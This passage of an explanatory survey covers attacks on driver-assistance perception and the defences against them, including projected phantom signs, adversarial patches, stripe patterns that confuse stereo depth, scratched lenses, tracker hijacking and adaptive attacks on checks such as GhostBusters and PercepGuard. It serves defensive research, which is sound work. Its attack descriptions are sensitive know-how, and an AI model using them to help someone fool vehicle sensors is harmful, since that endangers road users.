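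Producing both signals on a road would also be hard, partly because the proposed infrared projector would have to overcome the infrared-blocking filter in car cameras.

### Checking whether the sensors agree

A consistency check detects disagreement between the sensors instead of voting on each object. When they disagree, the system can give one sensor less weight, warn the driver or slow down. The check also works with learned fusion, because engineers can add it without changing the model.

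LIFE, a published check, matches the objects detected by the camera and the lidar, compares distinctive points in the images with the lidar's distances, and compares each sensor's data with a prediction of that data. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, LIFE is well suited to catching isolated false points. They argue that it would miss a frustum attack, because the false points line up with a real object, but they did not test this. LIFE's own evaluation used a pair of cameras, which can measure distance, so their argument may be weaker against LIFE than against a check with only one camera.

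Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple measure of disagreement for camera and radar:

$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here *d*<sub>c</sub> and *d*<sub>r</sub> are the distances according to the camera and the radar, and *σ*<sub>c</sub> and *σ*<sub>r</sub> are their uncertainties. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. The researchers propose this for future work and have not tested it as a defence.

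In the earlier example, a pattern on a car 40 metres ahead makes the camera estimate 55 metres. If the camera's uncertainty is 4 metres and the radar's is 0.5, then *e* is 15 divided by 4.5, or about 3.3. An ordinary disagreement of 3 metres would give about 0.7. Engineers could set an alarm threshold of 2 using only normal driving data.

An adaptive attacker could stay under that threshold in at least two ways. One is to shift the camera's estimate by just under 9 metres, which keeps *e* below 2. The other is to increase the camera's uncertainty as well. If the pattern raised it from 4 metres to 12, the full 15-metre error would give an *e* of only 1.2. A limit on the camera's uncertainty would prevent the second attack, but it might also raise alarms in heavy rain.

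The formula also needs a radar distance to compare with. There may be no radar reading in the direction of a phantom, so the system has to decide whether a missing reading counts as disagreement with the camera. This is easier with lidar, which still measures the distance to the road when an image is projected onto it.

A disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both sensors' readings with predictions from earlier frames, or training a small network to estimate how reliable each sensor is. One training method they propose would use deliberately corrupted camera and radar data. If those corruptions imitate attacks, the network, unlike the formula, is a defence trained on attacks.

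Any check that can reject a fake object, including a veto by one sensor in a vote, may also help an attacker hide a real one. CARLO, a defence that uses lidar alone, rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, as they would if the object were fake. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points behind real cars, so that the laser seemed to have passed through those too. With up to 200 false points, they made CARLO reject real objects 50 metres away in more than 40% of attempts.

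### The argument over cameras alone

In May 2021, Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar. Elon Musk had argued on Twitter that when radar and vision give conflicting readings, the car has to rely on one of them, and that vision is much more precise. In August 2025, he wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of such conflicts, and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to improve safety.

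Musk is right to ask which sensor to believe, because a car with two sensors and no other information has to give up some protection against either fake objects or missed ones. But removing the radar leaves the camera's mistakes in place and takes away the disagreement that could have revealed them. Musk's argument is stronger if the radar is wrong much more often than the camera, which may have been true of the older radars in Tesla's cars. It is weaker for lidar, which measures distance better than a camera.

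Mobileye's self-driving systems have one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the road, and Mobileye aims for each to be able to drive the car without the other, a design it calls "True Redundancy". If each subsystem made a serious error in one hour out of 10,000, and the errors were independent, both would err in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

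This keeps the two sources separate until late in the process, so a patch on the camera side can't affect the lidar side as it did in the models Cheng and colleagues attacked. The arithmetic is still valid only if the two sources fail independently, which is reasonable to expect for many accidental errors but not for something like the dented cone. Mobileye designed this arrangement for self-driving cars. Its driver-assistance products rely mainly on cameras, so most drivers who use Mobileye's technology don't have the second subsystem.

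Other makers have removed lidar or plan to add it. XPeng dropped lidar from updated models in 2025 and kept radar alongside the cameras. Volvo, which had promoted lidar as a safety feature of its EX90, removed it for the 2026 model year. Volvo blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its obligations, so the decision isn't evidence that lidar had failed to make the car safer. In December 2025, Rivian announced that it would add lidar to its R2, starting in late 2026.

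## Cross-checks within the camera system

A car without radar or lidar can still check its camera data. Software can analyse one picture in several ways and look for conflicts between the results, or compare pictures from two cameras. The first method needs no new hardware, so a carmaker could add it to existing cars with a software update. However, every analysis uses the same picture, so a realistic fake may fool all of them.

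### Four small networks and a combiner

After showing that a Tesla and a Mobileye unit reacted to phantoms, Nassi and colleagues built a phantom detector called GhostBusters. It runs after the car's ordinary sign detector. When that detector reports a sign, GhostBusters cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the frame and prepares four small images, one for each of four neural networks. A patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes how:

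- For context, the software keeps about a ninth of the frame around the sign, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks out the middle, where the sign was. The network estimates whether a sign belongs in that spot.
- For surface, it crops the picture tightly around the sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves showing through the sign suggest a projection.
- For light, it uses the same tight crop but keeps only the highest of each pixel's red, green and blue values. This leaves a map of brightness, which differs between a painted sign and a projected one.
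- For depth, it measures how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. As the car drives, a sign on a post shifts against the wall behind it, while a sign projected onto the wall moves with the wall.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It receives the internal values of the four networks instead of their decisions, so it can learn which combinations of clues matter. Requiring all four networks to agree would not have worked, because at least one disagreed with the others on 90% of the images.

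With the alarm threshold set so that no genuine sign in the test set raised an alarm, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. When added behind seven published sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average rate at which phantoms fooled them from about 90% to less than 1%. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The zero false positive rate was measured on a few thousand images, far fewer than the number of objects a car encounters in ordinary use.

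### What GhostBusters learned from

Nassi and colleagues recorded two sets of images with a dashcam. They filmed real signs while driving through city streets at night, and then drove past signs that they had projected onto nine different surfaces. They used a separate set of ordinary road scenes for the context network.

| Part of GhostBusters | Examples of "real" | Examples of "fake" | Attack data? |
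|---|---|---|---|
| Context network | Surroundings of real signs | Road scenes without a sign | No |
| Surface, light and depth networks | Real signs | Projected signs | Yes |
| Combiner | The four networks' values for real signs | Their values for projected signs | Yes |

GhostBusters therefore requires adversarial training data, even though it is an added module that leaves the car's main detector unchanged. Nassi and colleagues were not trying to avoid such data. They attribute the phantom problem to a gap in training, which GhostBusters fills with the missing examples.

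Training on phantoms also limits what the 99.4% shows. The test images came from the same recordings as the training images, so their phantoms are signs projected at night onto surfaces like those in training. A billboard in daylight differs from these because its screen is smooth and emits its own light. The tests covered only signs, although the patent application also covers pedestrians, like the projected one that slowed the Tesla.

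The researchers also tested the networks against an adaptive attacker, using eight published methods that rely on full knowledge of the model. The committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than that of any one network alone. They also argue that physical conditions limit the attacker, who controls the projected picture but not the bricks it lands on, the car's headlights or the location of smooth surfaces. This argument is good for a projector on a drone, but weaker if someone puts a blank white board on a post and projects a stop sign onto it. The surface is then smooth, the location is plausible and the sign is as flat as a real one, so the committee could detect the fake only by its light. However, an attacker willing to put up a board could simply put up a physical sign instead.

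The context network already works without phantom images, and other parts of the idea could too. The patent application also lists the object's size, angle and sharpness as clues, and suggests shining a light on the object to see how it reflects. Engineers could turn some of these into fixed rules, such as rejecting a stop sign that is half the regulation size. The inventors did not build these clues into the version they tested.

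### Comparing boxes with outlines

An adversarial pattern can be easier to catch than a phantom because the attacker computes it to mislead a particular model, and it may mislead another model in a different way. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, published in August 2026 by three researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, compares the outputs of two models that many driving systems already run. An object detector draws a box around each object, and an instance segmentation model traces each object's outline. Both learn only from ordinary driving images.

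A box and an outline match if they overlap enough, for example by 50%, and have the same label. The researchers calculate what share of each model's detections has a match:

$$C_{\text{det}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}}, \qquad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

Here *M* is the number of matches, and *N*<sub>det</sub> and *N*<sub>seg</sub> are the numbers of objects that the detector and the segmentation model report. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

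$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}$$

Suppose the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and seven match. The matches make up 0.70 of the detector's objects and 0.875 of the segmentation model's, and the score, which is the harmonic mean of these shares, is 0.78. Now suppose an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, including all eight that the segmentation model reports. The shares are then 0.2 and 1. Their ordinary average would still be 0.6, but their harmonic mean is 0.33, because it stays low when either share is low. If the score falls below a threshold, the system flags the image as attacked. Engineers can choose the threshold from genuine images alone, so this defence can do without adversarial training data.

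The researchers tested all 30 pairings of six detectors and five segmentation models on 1,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes. They attacked each of the 11 models in turn with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, changing any pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. They summarised the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

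An attacker on the road can't change every pixel, so the researchers also printed a stop sign with a computed pattern and drove a test vehicle toward it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign but the segmentation model still found it. The system logged an alert, but the vehicle did not act on it. The test used only one sign, and its pattern targeted only one of the two models.

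The score also covers the whole image, so it could hide an attack on a single object. Suppose both models find the same ten cars, and the detector alone reports a false pedestrian. Ten of the detector's 11 detections and all ten of the other model's match, so the score is 0.95. One of the pairs in the study averaged 0.91 on clean images, so no sensible threshold would catch the false pedestrian. The same false pedestrian on an empty road would leave no matches, and the system would flag it. Comparing objects one by one would solve the problem on busy roads, but it would raise an alarm whenever the models disagree about a distant car.

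### Why similar models made the best pairs

The researchers found that the best pairs of models shared the same general design and the same type of feature-extracting backbone. One might have expected very different models to work best together, since two independent sensors are usually better than two that fail together.

There seem to be two reasons. First, similar models agree more often on clean images, which leaves more room for the score to fall. Second, an attack on one tends to affect the other too, but causes different errors. In one such pair, an attack computed against the detector made both models report objects that weren't there, and the detector reported many more false riders and motorcycles than its partner. When the models were very different, the attack often only partly disrupted the second, so more detections still matched. Some of these pairs also disagreed on clean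 images, where one segmentation model, Mask2Former, reported many objects that weren't there.

This makes sense for an alarm, which only needs the two models to be wrong in different ways, but it is less useful for a car that has to keep driving. The table shows how one attack, computed against the detector Faster R-CNN, affected three models. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is a model's precision score averaged over object types.

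| Model | Clean images | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Mask R-CNN (similar segmentation model) | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Mask2Former (different segmentation model) | 21.0 | 9.4 |

Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are one of the best pairs for detecting the attack, but neither gives usable information about the road during it. Mask2Former is less useful for detection but keeps almost half the score it gets without the attack. A carmaker would have to choose between the clearest warning and a second model whose output might still be correct.

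As with two sensors that disagree, a low score can't show which model is wrong. The segmentation model was right about the printed stop sign, but an attacker could have targeted that model instead.

### An attacker who makes the models agree

An adaptive attacker would try to fool both models at once. The researchers first tried this by maximizing the sum of the two models' losses. This ruined both outputs, but the errors didn't match, and the average consistency score was only 0.34.

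They then gave the attack a second goal, which was to make the models' proposed detections resemble each other:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \beta\,L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)\,(L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{seg}})$$

*L*<sub>con</sub> measures how similar the two sets of proposals are, and *L*<sub>det</sub> and *L*<sub>seg</sub> measure how wrong each model is. The weight *β* sets how much the attacker prioritizes agreement.

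| | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both that also seeks agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack raised the consistency score to 0.52 and still left both models nearly useless. With *β* at 0.995, the AUC fell to 0.95. The defence did well for one under adaptive attack, and much better than the filters that failed against adversarial clothing. But this probably isn't the worst case, because the researchers see room to improve how their attack measures agreement.

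The clean scores in the table also match those of a pair with different backbones, which is not one of the best pairs. Similar models might be easier to push toward the same wrong answer, since a pattern that affects one also affects the other. If so, the pairs that scored 99.9% against a simple attack could do worse than 0.95 against this one. Running the same attack on the best pair would show whether this happens.

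### Against a detector trained on attacks

The Qualcomm researchers compared their check with RobustDet, which adds a small network that estimates whether an image is genuine or attacked. The detector then adjusts its filters based on that estimate. The added network is trained on both genuine and attacked images, so RobustDet uses attack data. The researchers applied RobustDet to Faster R-CNN and attacked the modified detector with the same settings as before.

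| | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with RobustDet |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean images | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| mAP under attack | 0.18 | 6.2 |

RobustDet lowered the detector's score on clean images by a third and raised its score under attack by six points. Neither result is good enough for driving. The researchers acknowledge that better training settings might improve both numbers, so this may not be the best that training on attacks can do. The PBCAT detector described earlier lost less than one point on clean images, but its task, finding people in photographs, is easier.

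The researchers also report a "detection rate" of 99.9% for their own check and 19% for RobustDet, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of attacked images that the check flags, and the second is the share in which RobustDet's output is close enough to the true objects. Comparing them therefore favours the check. When the consistency check flags an image, the ordinary detector behind it still scores 0.18, and the car has to handle that poor output.

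Memory use and speed are easier to compare. The two models in the consistency check together take up 350 megabytes and process 20 frames per second, while RobustDet takes up 643 megabytes and processes 11 frames per second on the same hardware. In a car that already runs both models, the check adds little more than the matching step. It also leaves the detector's accuracy on clean images unchanged, although false alarms could still affect how the car drives.

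### Measuring depth with two cameras

The detector and the segmentation model both learn what a pedestrian looks like, so both would probably report a convincing projection as a pedestrian. The Qualcomm researchers suggest comparing segmentation with depth estimates in future. A network that estimates depth from a single picture might not help much, because it also relies on how things look, whereas two cameras can measure depth directly.

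The cameras sit side by side and see each object in slightly different positions. The difference, called disparity, is larger for nearby objects. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *d* is the disparity in pixels, the distance to the object is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes 30 centimetres as a common spacing between cameras. At that spacing, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object has a disparity of 15 pixels at 20 metres and 5 pixels at 60 metres.

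Comparing disparity at the feet and head could expose the projected child in the earlier example, whose image stretches along the road from 20 to 60 metres. A real child 20 metres away would have a disparity of about 15 pixels at both the feet and the head. The projection's disparity would fall from 15 pixels at the feet to 5 at the head because the image lies flat on the road. Engineers could write a fixed rule to test whether a reported pedestrian stands upright without using any pictures of phantoms.

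Stereo distance measurements get less accurate as distance increases. A one-pixel error changes a reading of 20 metres to 19 or 21, but a reading of 60 metres to 50 or 75. The check also needs a second camera, and the two cameras have to stay precisely aligned for the life of the car.

### Stripes that confuse the match

To find the disparity, software takes a small piece of the left picture and looks for it along the same row of the right picture. This works well on a face or a number plate, but it is harder on a picket fence, where every slat looks like the next. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) explains that such patterns give several equally good matches, and only the match that lines up the beginning and end of the object is correct.

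If the pattern repeats every *p* pixels, the possible distances are

$$Z_k = \frac{fB}{d + kp}, \qquad k = \ldots, -1, 0, 1, \ldots$$

Suppose the back of a van 20 metres ahead has stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres, which is 5 pixels in the picture. The true disparity is 15 pixels, but 10 and 20 match just as well. The software could therefore place the van at 30 metres, which would delay braking, or at 15 metres, which could trigger braking unnecessarily.

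The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affects a range of depth sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The pattern did not have to cover the whole scene. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

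*DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating textures which fooled depth networks on a computer had little effect as physical patches. Patches with regular gaps between the repeated stripes worked much better, including on Intel's RealSense depth cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* found that patches computed for one depth network rarely worked on another, and those that did tended to have repetitive textures. An attacker who uses repetition may therefore not need to know which network the car runs.

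The University of Florida team added code to conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and stop the software from choosing a wrong depth. The team also changed the neural networks so that they respond differently when such patterns appear. Rampazzi presents this as an alternative to adding training data, because it deals with the cause of the error. The team tested the fixes in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

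At least for conventional algorithms, this is close to what a defence without attack data should look like, because the fix is a rule about matching. The university's announcement leaves out success and false alarm rates, and whether the modified networks had to be trained on examples of the patterns. The full study is due at a security conference in November.

Recognising an ambiguous pattern doesn't always reveal the right distance. If the software then reports "distance unknown", an attacker could use stripes to switch off the depth check. A projected pedestrian in a striped coat might then make the car brake, if the car treats an unknown distance as a reason for caution.

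### Other ways to fool two cameras

Besides stripes, printed textures and projected light can distort stereo depth measurements. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered a vehicle with a printed texture that made it blend into the background in the depth measurements. They tested the attack in simulation and with real pairs of cameras. DoubleStar, an attack by Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022), creates a false obstacle by projecting light at the cameras from a long distance to cause lens flare.

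An attacker with access to the car could also damage a lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratches designed to make objects seem nearer or farther away. The researchers scratched only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, and the attack still worked. The clean picture doesn't reveal the fault because stereo software needs both pictures for every measurement and has no third picture to show which of the two is wrong.

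The same study tried three defences:

- Removing the flare from the picture reduced the error but risked removing real details as well.
- General image enhancement left some of the error in place and sometimes made it larger.
- Adversarial training failed once the researchers designed a new scratch for the retrained model.

The paper concludes that a defence against scratched camera lenses probably has to inspect the lens itself. Training on attack data and checking depth both fail against this attack. However, it is much harder to carry out than an attack with a sticker or a projector, because the attacker has to get close enough to a parked car to scratch its camera precisely.

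### Would a believable fake cause a disagreement?

A check can detect a fake only if the fake makes two readings differ. The table applies the two main comparisons to fakes from the earlier examples. The entries follow from how the checks work, and most of these combinations have no published test.

| Fake | Detector against segmentation | Depth from two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto the road | No conflict, since both report a pedestrian | Conflict, since the surface is flat road |
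| Wall painted to look like open road | No conflict, since both report open road | Conflict, since there is a wall |
| Stickers computed to hide a stop sign | Conflict, unless the pattern fools both models | An upright plate, but no way to read it |
| Stop sign on a billboard | No conflict, since both report a sign | No conflict, since a real sign is also flat and upright |

A car could use both comparisons, since they cover different attacks. Comparing the models can catch patterns that exploit a quirk in one of them, while checking depth can catch fakes with the wrong shape.

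The stop sign on a billboard passes both checks, but its size might reveal that it is fake. An object's real width is its width in pixels times its distance, divided by the focal length. A standard American stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, so 20 metres away it should cover about 38 pixels. The television that stopped a Tesla on a campus road had a 42-inch screen, which is only about 52 centimetres high if it had the usual proportions. A full-size stop sign would not have fitted on it, so a car that could measure the sign's size would have had a reason to ignore it. But a roadside billboard is large enough to show a sign at full size.

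The remaining cue is the sign's surroundings. A real sign usually stands on a post some distance in front of its background, while a sign pictured on a billboard is at the same depth as the rest of the panel. A rule could reject signs at the same depth as their background, and a context network trained on ordinary roads might flag a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement. But road authorities also fix real signs to walls and overhead gantries, and work crews put temporary ones on the backs of trucks. A check strict enough to reject every billboard sign would also reject some of these.

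## Memory, tracking and maps

Driver-assistance software can test how long an object lasts, how it moves and whether a map lists it, without training on examples of attacks. These tests use the many pictures a car takes as it approaches the object, along with a rough estimate of the car's own location. They can add evidence that individual pictures lack, since a stop sign on a full-size billboard can have the right lettering, size and distance in every picture.

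### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

The best evidence on how timing affects production cars comes from a study Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep the makers anonymous, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and don't say which four they tested.

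The team made stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs using three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. One car could read both kinds of sign and the other three could read only one, so there were five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, detector and pairing.

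The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing the sign, or a speed limit when passing the sign. The cars displayed every sign when the signs had no stickers.

| Car | Remembers signs? | Successful attacks on stop signs | Successful attacks on speed limits |
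|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Car can't read them |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | Car can't read them | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Car can't read them | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. RP2 worked when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked when computed on YOLO v5. FTE failed against all four cars, although the paper that introduced it had reported fooling a commercially available car.

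Every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. The 90 runs therefore provide little more information than 30 would have, and a different choice of cars could have changed the rate considerably.

### Signs that outlast their removal

Wang and colleagues then tried to explain the low rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited up to a minute. Then they drove past the empty spot.

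Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. All three displayed the speed limit on reaching the sign's location, and the one car that could read both stop signs and speed limit signs kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed that location. This happened in every trial, even after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary tracking software forgets an object within about three seconds. The researchers call the longer memory spatial memorization because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes.

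The design is sensible even if nobody attacks the car, because a truck can block the camera's view of a sign, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onward.

This memory also makes hiding a sign harder than faking one, because stickers have to work every time the car could store the sign, while a fake has to work only once.

### The odds of hiding and faking

To calculate this effect, Wang and colleagues start with the distance *d* at which a system normally detects a sign. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store the sign, it covers *vt* metres per attempt, so the approach gives it *d*/(*vt*) chances. The researchers divide the approach into *n* equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one. For a hiding attack, with shares *f*<sub>HA</sub>, the chance of success against the whole system is

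$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

For an appearing attack, with shares *f*<sub>AA</sub>, it is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The exponent is the number of chances in each stretch. If each stretch contains exactly one chance, and the attack works with the same probability *p* each time, the formulas become

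$$p^{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If each attack has a 50% chance of working on any single occasion (*p* = 0.5), then over ten occasions the hiding attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time and the appearing attack about 99.9%.

These figures are extremes because real frames are correlated, with the camera seeing the same sticker in the same light a moment later, from slightly closer. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work 50% of the time. The true figures lie between these extremes and 50%, and the all-or-nothing results on the four cars suggest a strong correlation.

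An attack's success also varies with distance. When the attacker knew the detector, RP2 hid a printed stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 57%, which sounds dangerous. At 30 mph, with half a second needed to store a sign, the formula gives 2.3%. If storing takes a full second, the result is 15%. The researchers averaged over several speeds and storage times:

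| Hiding attack, detector known to attacker | Average share of frames | Success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB can also make fake signs appear, an attack that scored 87.6% by the same method. When transferred to other detectors, SIB scored 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. These figures combine outdoor measurements on open detectors with a formula, so they are estimates of what a car would do. Ma and colleagues achieved 97% with fake signs on two production cars, which fits the pattern, but they didn't compare cars with and without memory.

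Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against attacks that hide a real sign only has to reveal it once, because the car will remember it, but a defence against fake signs has to work every time. A weak filter might therefore be enough to protect real signs and almost useless against fake ones.

When a speed-limit sign has been altered so that the camera reads 35 as 85, the limit the car uses depends on which reading it keeps. If later readings don't replace earlier ones, the car keeps the reading from farthest away. Otherwise, it keeps the one from its last view before passing the sign, which is usually the clearest.

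### Memory is only part of the explanation

C1, the car without memory, resisted all six attacks it faced, and both successful attacks were against C2, which has memory. If memory were the main reason the attacks failed, C1 should have been the easiest to fool. Something else must have protected it, most likely a detector that doesn't share the weaknesses of the two open ones.

The scoring complicates this comparison. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so a brief display on C1 probably counted in the car's favour, much as a remembered sign would have. The test also can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between the cars. That would require running the same car with its memory on and off, which only the maker could easily arrange.

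The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a 50-metre approach takes 22 seconds. At 30 mph it takes less than four, so the car has about a sixth as many chances to store the sign. Stickers that failed on the roof might do better on a road, although blur and changing angles at higher speeds could make them less effective.

### Waiting before acting

Tracking software usually waits until an obstacle has been detected in several frames before it starts a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds from earlier work on tracking. The software starts a track after 0.2 seconds of continuous detection and drops it after two seconds without a detection. At 30 frames per second, these are 6 and 60 frames, though real systems often use smaller numbers.

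The six-frame rule would reject a sign that flashes for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement, because the flash lasts fewer than four frames. It also makes an unreliable adversarial pattern less effective. If a pattern creates a false object in half of all frames, independently, the chance of six consecutive detections during a two-second approach is about 37%. Without the rule, a false object would be almost certain. But an attacker who knows the rule can leave the fake in view longer, and a steady projection passes any threshold that a real pedestrian passes.

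A longer wait would reject longer flashes, but at 70 mph the car covers almost 16 metres in half a second. Suppose it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and would have stopped just short of a stationary obstacle. If it starts braking half a second later, it hits the obstacle at about 35 mph.

The car can avoid that loss when the camera detects the obstacle well before the car has to brake, because the wait is over by then. The loss matters most when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

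Real objects can also fail a persistence test. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool for monitoring perception software, includes a rule that any object confidently detected away from the edges of the image must also have been detected in the previous frame. This rule would flag a sign that appears in the middle of a billboard, but also a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. *PerceMon* also notes that detectors often miss real objects in consecutive frames. If a detector has an independent 90% chance of finding a pedestrian in each frame, it has a 53% chance of finding them in all of the first six.

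Engineers can loosen the rule to any six of eight frames, which raises the pedestrian's chance of being detected to 96%. But a fake that works in half of all frames then has a 14% chance of passing in any given eight, compared with under 2% for six in a row. As with voting between two sensors, a stricter rule blocks more false objects but also misses more real ones.

### Turning the tracker against the car

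The two-second threshold makes a tracked object hard to hide because an attacker has to erase it from 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that even a 98% success rate per frame would not be enough. If the outcome in each frame were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate per frame would erase the object from all 60 only about 36% of the time.

They then found a way to use the tracker's memory against it, called tracker hijacking. Suppose a car follows another that has a computed patch on its back:

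1. The patch makes the detector miss the lead car and report a similar box slightly to one side.
2. The false box still overlaps the expected position, so the tracker accepts it as the same car. It concludes that the car is moving sideways.
3. After two or three frames, the patch stops working and the detector finds the lead car again. But the old track has drifted too far away to match it.
4. The old track continues as a ghost for up to two seconds. The real car has no track until the detector has found it in six more frames.

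Jia and colleagues tested this by digitally altering 20 video clips of real driving. Attacking three frames was enough for nearly 100% success. An attack that only erased the car from three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes a physical version of the attack that doesn't require knowledge of the tracking algorithm.

The more worrying use of hijacking is probably to make a parked car seem to pull out. A ghost car that crosses the lane for two seconds is there long enough to trigger hard braking. Hiding a lead car for the 0.2 seconds it takes to start a new track would rarely cause a crash by itself, since the distance between two cars at similar speeds barely changes in that time. An attacker would have to repeat the hijacking.

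Shortening the two-second threshold would remove the ghost sooner, but it would also make real objects easier to erase. Another option is a rule against sudden jumps, such as the requirement in *PerceMon* that an object's boxes in consecutive frames overlap by more than 30%. But the attacker already chooses a false box that overlaps enough to deceive the tracker, so the box might pass this rule too.

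### Does it move like a person?

A picture of a pedestrian on the back of a truck looks like a person but moves like a truck. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a check that uses this kind of mismatch. For each tracked object, it takes the position, height and width of the bounding box in every frame. A small neural network uses only these numbers to classify the object as a car, a pedestrian or something else. If the result differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

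The network learns only from ordinary driving, so the defence needs no attack data. The check also doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the detector, because it doesn't use the image.

Man and colleagues tried to make a detector label cars as people, using patches on recorded road scenes and in a simulator. Their adaptive attacker also tried to change the shape and position of the detector's bounding boxes.

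| Attack | Data | Does the check also use speeds? | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of the check | Road video | No | Over 99% |
| Large patch, adaptive attacker | Road video | No | 86% |
| Projection over most of the scene, adaptive attacker | Road video | No | 42% |
| Large patch, adaptive attacker | Simulator | Yes | 99% |
| Large patch and false reading of the car's own speed | Simulator | Yes | 85% |
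| Projection over most of the scene, adaptive attacker | Simulator | Yes | 97% |

Speed helps because a person can't stay ten metres in front of a car doing 40 mph. The attacker can change the shape of the box but not the car's speed. The improvement from 86% to 99% isn't a reliable measurement, though, because one figure comes from road video and the other from a simulator.

The team also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and used a projector in a following vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed happened at 2 mph, when a truck moves about as fast as a person walks.

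PercepGuard's main weakness is false alarms. It wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects in the road video and 8% in the simulator. The full video collection contains about 80 objects per 40-second clip, so checking every object would raise about four false alarms per clip. Checking only objects in the car's path would reduce the number of false alarms, but a 5% rate would still be far too high for a check that could overrule the brakes. The researchers recommend using the alarm as an input to the planning software rather than as a command to ignore the object.

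PercepGuard may also need more than the 0.17 seconds that Man and colleagues give, which is the time five frames take at 30 frames per second. Their videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered most of a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so they might be harder for the network to tell apart.

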